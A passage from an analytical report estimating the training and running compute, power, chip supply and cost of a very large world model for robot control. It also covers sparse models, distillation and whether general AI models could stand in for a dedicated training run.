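Only the first figure is within the range researchers have tested. The last figure is about 750 times the 68 trillion, for a clip that would look tiny and blurred. It is lower than the figure for a single 32 × 32 picture partly because the tokenizer had already discarded some of the detail.

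A latent predictor goes further and discards most of the detail. Its encoder learns to predict the latent description of hidden parts of a picture or clip from the visible parts. This favours features that can be predicted from the visible parts, such as the outline of a half-hidden cup, over unpredictable ones, such as the exact pattern of scratches on it. The second network then needs no parameters for the scratches when it predicts the next latent description.

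In RoboJEPA, Zholus and colleagues report that their models learned to move a gripper to a target, and to move an object the gripper already held, at a level of compute that corresponds to models of 50 to 100 million parameters. Even 100 million is less than a hundred-thousandth of the 68-trillion estimate. Both tasks are simple, however, because a robot can solve them by moving towards the goal at every step.

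Size still matters for predicting contact between objects. When the predictions were turned back into video, only the larger models showed contact between gripper and object and changes of shape such as folding. The smaller models blurred them. Predicting contact reliably may therefore take many more parameters, even when the model doesn't have to predict pixels. RoboJEPA's parameter counts also leave out the encoder, which was kept fixed, so they understate the total size of what the robot has to run.

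Latent predictions are also harder to check. In Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?*, the researcher Yunzhu Li says that visual predictions make a system easier for developers to debug. Using a decoder to turn latent predictions into video only partly solves this problem. RoboJEPA's encoder processes one frame in four and the decoder generates the three in between, so the video can look smooth even where the latent predictions contain no information about the motion.

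### Compact laws and simulators

The laws of motion take up very little space, so a network that worked with them directly might not need to be large. In Guo and colleagues' 2026 experiments with the Rubik's Cube, for example, a small network that received the colours as symbols tracked the cube more accurately than their largest video model, which had about 350 times as many parameters. The larger model presumably used most of its capacity to draw the cube and keep track of hidden stickers.

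But the small network succeeded because the researchers had already reduced the scene to a list of colours, whereas a robot has to extract the equivalent list from its camera. Training on video also doesn't seem to make a network find compact laws by itself. Kang and colleagues concluded from the copying in their experiments that scale alone was not enough.

Developers can instead build in the physics they already know. RoboJEPA does this in a small way. For many of its robots, it calculates the robot's next pose by adding the commanded movement to the present pose, rather than using a trained network to predict it. This works only if the robot moves as commanded. For robots with more complicated responses, the developers set the pose input to zero and use the network to predict the effect of the command.

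A simulator can also provide the exact state of a scene during training. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training a video model to predict both the picture and the cube's colours reduced the model size needed by a factor of about 27. The simulator labelled the colours perfectly in every frame, whereas real recordings rarely come with labels for each object's weight, friction and hidden shape.

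NVIDIA's *What Is a World Model?* says that explicit physical rules work well in controlled settings but not in changing and unexpected ones, and that world models will complement simulators rather than replace them. Combining the two is easiest for a rigid object in free flight, where a simulator needs only a few numbers. Simulators are least accurate for cloth, food and most kinds of contact, so the learned model would still have to predict most of what happens in those cases.

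### Using part of the model at a time

A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each input. In the most common design, a mixture of experts, the network contains many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each input to a few of them. Developers can therefore add capacity without increasing compute in proportion. A world model might use different experts for a road and for a kitchen sink.

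Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its roughly 1 trillion parameters for each token. If a 68-trillion-parameter world model used the same share, it would use about 2.2 trillion parameters per token, and one pass over the 1,350 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 5.5 × 10²⁹. The developer would still have to store the whole model, which would take up about 135 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The saving assumes that a sparse model learns as much from each token as a dense one of the same total size, but the 20-token rule comes from dense models, which use every parameter for each token.

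Some video generators already work this way. The version of Wan 2.2 listed in benchmarks at 14 billion parameters, released in 2025, contains two networks of about that size. One handles the early noise-removal steps, when the layout of the scene takes shape, and the other handles the later steps, which add detail. Together they have about 27 billion parameters, but only about half are used at each step. In tests by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, this version scored about twice as high on average for physical consistency as the dense 5-billion-parameter version. But it also uses almost three times as many parameters at each step, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the second network.

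## Whether available compute can train and run such a model

A 68-trillion-parameter world model would take about 5.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP to train on all web video, or about 1.7 × 10²⁸ if it were as sparse as Kimi K2. No robot model has been trained with close to either amount of compute.

### What robot models use now

Epoch AI compared trends in training compute, using data up to mid-2025, and found that robot manipulation models typically used about 1% as much as the largest AI models in other fields. One of the largest manipulation models, a 7-billion-parameter Cosmos model that researchers fine-tuned on DROID's robot recordings, used 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4, a language model from xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or roughly 360 times as much. Epoch AI left out many robot models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it could not estimate their compute to within a factor of about 30.

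Little of this compute was used for training specific to robotics. The comparison counts all earlier training of any network that affects the robot's actions, so the figure for Google DeepMind's RT-2 includes the training of its vision-language model. The largest robotics-specific training effort, for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5, used about 10²³ FLOP, or one five-thousandth of Grok 4's total.

Robot-specific training seems to have grown little since. RoboJEPA's largest run, published in October 2026, used 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, not counting the training of its encoder. Among video models, the 16-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 used about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, if it trained on all 20 trillion tokens that NVIDIA reports. Epoch AI estimated a higher figure, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for the largest of the first Cosmos models.

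Language-model developers seldom publish their training compute, so their side of the comparison is harder to update. If the largest training runs have kept growing by 4 to 4.6 times a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, they reached 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, about 2,000 times the estimate for Cosmos 3.

### Whether compute is the obstacle

Epoch AI infers that compute does not currently limit robot manipulation. Many of the strongest manipulation systems come from laboratories that also build much larger models, so they could use more compute for manipulation if it helped. Epoch AI suggests that scarce robot data and hardware constraints stop them from using more compute well. If those constraints ease, developers could quickly use the spare compute, and robots might improve faster than they have in the past.

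The evidence that data is the main constraint is fairly informal, since it comes from correspondence with experts and public comments. The inference also fits some developers better than others. Google and NVIDIA have enormous numbers of chips, but Physical Intelligence and Figure don't train frontier language models and may have less to spend.

Compute could become the obstacle sooner than the 1% figure suggests, because a developer with more data will usually want a larger model too. If both grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of the data. RoboJEPA's largest run came close to exhausting 6,692 hours of robot activity. Suppose a developer had 73 times as many hours and made the model 73 times larger:

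6,692 × 73 ≈ 490,000 hours

8 billion × 73 ≈ 580 billion parameters

9.5 × 10²² × 73² ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If each hour yields as many tokens as before and the model trains on the data the same number of times, half a million hours would be enough to use all the compute in a training run the size of Grok 4's. Generalist had already collected that many hours by April 2026, though from people wearing recording devices rather than from robots.

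### What 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would buy

At 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N, so the compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². For a run the size of Grok 4's,

N = √(5 × 10²⁶ / 120) ≈ 2 × 10¹², or about 2 trillion parameters

D = 20N ≈ 41 trillion tokens

The model would be about as large as Llama 4 Behemoth. It would train on 3% of the 1,350 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for web video.

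The amount of video in 41 trillion tokens depends on the tokenizer. At 10 tokens a second, the rate used for the 1,350 trillion figure, it is about 1.1 billion hours, far more than any developer is known to have collected. NVIDIA's 8×16×16 tokenizer produces 10,800 tokens a second, which reduces the total to about 1 million hours, less than NVIDIA may have kept for the first Cosmos models.

The 6ND rule can also greatly underestimate the compute needed to train on high-resolution video. At 240 by 320 pixels, it gives about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for one training step of the 8-billion-parameter RoboJEPA, close to the 3.05 × 10¹⁷ that Zholus and colleagues counted. They then fine-tuned the model on video from three cameras at 720p. The rule gives about 10¹⁸ FLOP for one of those steps, but they counted 1.9 × 10¹⁹, roughly 18 times as much. They attribute this to attention, which the rule leaves out.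 A developer using high-resolution video may therefore be able to train on far fewer than 41 trillion tokens with the same compute.

### How long a thousandfold increase would take

The full target of 5.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 1,100 times Grok 4's training compute. At a growth rate of g times a year, reaching it takes

t = ln(1,100) / ln(g) years

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that frontier training compute was growing by a factor of about 4 a year. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses 4.6. At a factor of 4 a year, the increase takes about five years from July 2025, until mid-2030. At a factor of 5, slightly faster than either estimate, it takes 4.4 years.

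The hardware has grown more slowly than that. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. It also finds that the capacity of all the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar rate for the leading AI supercomputers, whose performance doubled every nine months. The largest training run can grow faster than the supply of chips if a developer runs it for longer, uses lower-precision arithmetic or takes a larger share of the chips, but none of these can continue indefinitely.

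Better algorithms would shorten the wait by reducing the compute needed to reach a given error. This reduction, called algorithmic efficiency, can come from a better network design, training recipe or choice of data. No one has measured its yearly rate for physical world models, so the table uses an assumed range, from no improvement to a threefold reduction each year.

| Growth in compute per year | Basis | Years with no efficiency gain | Years at 1.5 times a year | Years at 3 times a year |
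|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Slightly above recent estimates | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 4 times | Frontier training runs, 2024 estimate | 5.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 3.3 times | Largest single data centre | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 times | New AI chips sold | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.5 |

The slowest case without efficiency gains ends in early 2033, and the fastest case with them ends in early 2028. With efficiency gains, the developer uses fewer than 5.5 × 10²⁹ operations to get the result that a run of that size would give with today's methods.

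Individual improvements can be much larger than threefold. In the Rubik's Cube experiments, training on the sticker colours as well as the video reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 30. But a developer can make an improvement like this only once, so it is weak evidence of what to expect every year.

A sparse model could also be trained sooner. A model as sparse as Kimi K2 would need 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 34 times Grok 4's compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, that increase would take about two and a half years.

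### Limits on power, chips and communication

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It identified power as the most likely limit on further growth, followed by chip manufacturing. The full target is 2.75 times that size.

| Limit | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) | Enough for 5.5 × 10²⁹? |
|---|---|---|---|
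| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | No |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Only in the upper part of the range |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Yes, at the central estimate of 100 million |
| Data links between sites | 4 to 20 petabits a second | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ | Yes, except near the bottom of the range |
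| Delays between training steps | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Yes |

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by starting from Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta trained with 16,000 H100s and 27 MW. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW. On the same assumptions, 5.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 16.5 GW.

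That is roughly twice what the analysts expected one company could gather. They projected 90 GW of US data-centre capacity in 2030, with other uses taking 60 GW. The company with the largest share might control a third of the remaining 30 GW and devote 80% of that to one training run, which comes to 8 GW.

More recent figures suggest that data centres can be built quickly. Epoch AI (2025) reports in a newsletter that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. According to the page *Epoch AI's AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If this continued, the record would rise from 1 GW to 16.5 GW in under three and a half years. According to the 2024 analysis, though, a single local grid is unlikely to supply more than 10 GW, so a developer would probably have to spread the run over several sites.

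An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Finishing the run in six months would therefore take about 87 million of them:

5.5 × 10²⁹ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 87 million

The world had just over 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If all of them had worked only on this run, it would have taken almost three years. But supply is growing fast. Broadcom alone shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page.

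If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year from January 2026, it would reach about 930 million H100 equivalents by mid-2030, and the run would occupy less than a tenth of them. But the stock in January 2026 already drew more than 10 GW. Even if chips became 28% more energy-efficient each year, the long-run rate in Epoch AI's analysis, the mid-2030 stock would need around 200 GW, more than twice the 2024 projection for all US data centres in 2030. Unless the world builds power for data centres much faster than the analysts expected, chip sales will slow down.

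Delays matter because training happens in sequence. In each step, the chips process a batch of tokens together, then update the parameters before starting the next batch. Within a step, each layer of the network needs the output of the one before it. RoboJEPA processed about 7.2 million tokens per step. At that rate, 1,350 trillion tokens would take 188 million steps, and finishing in nine months would leave about an eighth of a second for each. A batch of 60 million tokens would allow about one second. Larger batches save time only up to a point, beyond which the extra tokens in each batch improve the model less and less.

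This conclusion depends heavily on the token count. The estimates for usable video alone give compute requirements ranging from 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twentieth of what xAI used for Grok 4, to 5.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than would be available in 2030 under even the highest estimates for power and chips.

### Running the model

A developer trains the model once, but a robot has to run it all day. A dense model with 68 trillion parameters needs 2N, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, for each token. To produce 1,000 tokens a second, it needs

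1.4 × 10¹⁴ × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

which is about 340 H100s at 40% utilisation. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is $680 an hour for one robot.

The real requirement would probably be higher. RoboJEPA uses 600 tokens for one moment seen from two cameras, and it predicts five moments for every second of motion. Keeping up with real time at that rate takes 3,000 tokens a second, or about 1,000 H100s. Storing the model's 135 terabytes alone takes about 1,700 H100s, since each holds 80 gigabytes. Several robots could share those chips, which would lower the cost per robot.

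A utilisation of 40% is also optimistic for this kind of work. Zholus and colleagues timed a 1-billion-parameter version of RoboJEPA on an H200, a chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. Predicting one step for 16 candidate plans at once took 217 milliseconds, nearly a third of which was overhead from launching thousands of small operations. Compiling the program in advance cut the time to 97 milliseconds, which works out at only about 20% utilisation, not counting attention. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic then made it only 1.11 times as fast on average, because multiplying by the parameters no longer took most of the time.

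All these figures are for predicting a single future. A planner has to compare many. On the real robot arm, RoboJEPA's search works like this:

1. The planner draws 4,096 random sequences of five actions each.
2. RoboJEPA predicts the outcome of every sequence.
3. The planner keeps the 20 sequences whose outcomes are closest to the goal and draws 4,096 new ones around them.
4. It repeats this for 15 rounds the first time and ten rounds for each later plan.
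5. The robot carries out the first two actions, and the planner starts again from the new camera images.

Ten rounds come to 204,800 predicted steps, or about 123 million tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process them, which would take over 80 minutes on one H100. The researchers connected the robot to a GPU cluster and cut the time to several seconds per plan, which they note is not real time. Each plan covers about one second of motion, and the robot carries out less than half of it before replanning.

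An attempt at a task takes 20 actions, which require ten plans. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, one attempt to pick up an object costs roughly $30.

A model with 68 trillion parameters would need 1.7 × 10²² FLOP for each plan, so six plans would use more compute than RoboJEPA's largest training run. Finishing one plan in a second would take about 42 million H100s, almost three times the world's stock in January 2026. So even if a dense world model this large could be trained, it could not control a robot through this kind of search.

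A better search would greatly reduce the compute needed for planning. RoboJEPA's planner starts from random movements, and Zholus and colleagues list as a limitation that it has no trained network to suggest promising ones. If such a network suggested 64 good sequences and two rounds were enough, the planner would need 640 predicted steps instead of 204,800. Running AI models is also becoming more efficient for other reasons. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while the computing capacity of its chips grew 2.6 times, although these figures are for language models.

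### Distilling a large model into a small one

A robot can run a small model trained to reproduce the outputs of a large world model, instead of running the large model itself. This training method is called distillation. The large model, or teacher, predicts what follows from many starting scenes and possible actions, and the small model, or student, trains on those predictions.

The teacher can predict how the same cup would respond to a gentle push, a hard push and a push from the other side, whereas a recording shows only the push that happened. If the teacher outputs probabilities, the student can also learn from one example that a cup has a 30% chance of falling, instead of needing many recordings of cups that fell or didn't.

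An 8-billion-parameter student would need about 8,500 times less compute per token than the 68-trillion-parameter teacher. But generating a trillion tokens of training data with the teacher would take about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a quarter of Grok 4's training compute. Training the student on those tokens would take only about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

Developers could also distil the whole planner. The large model would search for good actions in advance, in a data centre, and the student would learn to output those actions directly. The robot would then need one forward pass per action and no search. It would lose some flexibility, because the student may handle only the kinds of goals it was trained on, whereas a planner can pursue a new goal from a single photograph.

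A distilled student model has less capacity than its teacher and copies the teacher's mistakes. The smaller RoboJEPA models blurred contact between gripper and object, which suggests that a small network may not represent everything a household robot needs. Those models learned from recordings rather than from a larger model, though, so they might have done better with a teacher. Distillation should work best for a robot with a narrow job, because a student for one warehouse, for example, can leave out roads, kitchens and nearly everything else the teacher learned from web video.

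### Who would pay

At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $700 million. Several companies could afford that. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

The full 5.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $760 billion at the same price, or $190 billion if chips did four times as much work per dollar by 2030. Epoch AI's central projection is that the largest training cluster will cost $200 billion in 2030, with a low scenario of $30 billion and a high one of $1 trillion. Those figures are for buying the whole cluster, which a company can use for many runs and for serving customers. Epoch AI also projects that investment will grow by only 20% a year after 2030, as power and chips become scarcer, so a run that is still too expensive in 2030 might remain so for several more years.

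It would be hard to recover the $190 billion from robot sales alone. Denain and Rivière thought annual production of up to 3 million humanoids was clearly achievable by the end of 2030. Spreading the $190 billion over that many robots would add about $63,000 to the price of each, before the cost of running the model. Spreading it over 30 million would reduce this to $6,300, but customers will buy that many only if the robots already work well.

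A world model would also compete with language models for chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Much of the rest belongs to companies such as Google, which could in principle train a giant world model. But Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for language-model output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so a company that set aside millions of chips for a world model would give up revenue those chips could earn immediately.

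The most likely buyer is therefore a company that expects to earn money from the same model in several ways. Google, for example, owns YouTube, designs its own chips and sells both video generation and language models. It could train one model on text and video together and treat robots as an additional use.

### Whether general models could replace the giant run

The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026; full essay on the Substack newsletter ameliakmichael, August 2026) suggests that robotics might not need a very large training run of its own. It notes that better language models have so far done little for robots. The vision-language models inside robot models are small, with 3 billion parameters in Physical Intelligence's π0 and 7 billion in Figure's Helix. Once such a component can recognise a cup and follow an instruction,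 making it smarter doesn't improve how the robot moves its hand.

According to the essay, this could change once general models pass some threshold of ability. They could control robots themselves, but would more likely make the decisions and use smaller models to control the movements, because a humanoid needs hundreds or thousands of adjustments a second to stay upright, far more than today's large models can make.

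General models could also improve how developers train robot models. They might write much more accurate simulators, work out the actions missing from existing video, or invent training methods that need less data. None of this would necessarily require many new recordings. Robotics could then advance suddenly, and faster than a scaling law fitted to today's methods would predict.

Early tests support the first possibility more than the second. Anthropic finds that newer general models improve most consistently at giving robots high-level commands. Direct control of a robot's movements is improving too, but less reliably from one model to the next. With humanoids, the models make progress only when a separate trained network handles the low-level physics. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, is more optimistic. It says the usual limitations of language models, slowness and a poor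 understanding of space and physics, are starting to disappear with models such as Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra. It relies partly on recent demonstrations, which show that a robot can do a task but not how often it succeeds.

A general model, however intelligent, can't extract from existing video what the camera never recorded, such as the weight of a mug that nobody touches. It could guess the weight from the setting or have a robot lift the mug and measure the force, but lifting it would mean collecting new data. A more accurate simulator would also need real measurements.

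The essay acknowledges that general models may not be able to make up for a lack of real-world robot data. Coding agents have become very useful but haven't dramatically sped up robotics, which the essay treats as possible evidence for this. It also suggests that ordinary robot training might succeed first, which would make the question irrelevant.

Even the modest version of the argument would change the compute estimate. If a general model plans the task and a small world model predicts only the next second or two of contact, the robot's developer pays only for the small model. A run the size of RoboJEPA's largest would cost about $130,000 in chip time at $2 per chip-hour.
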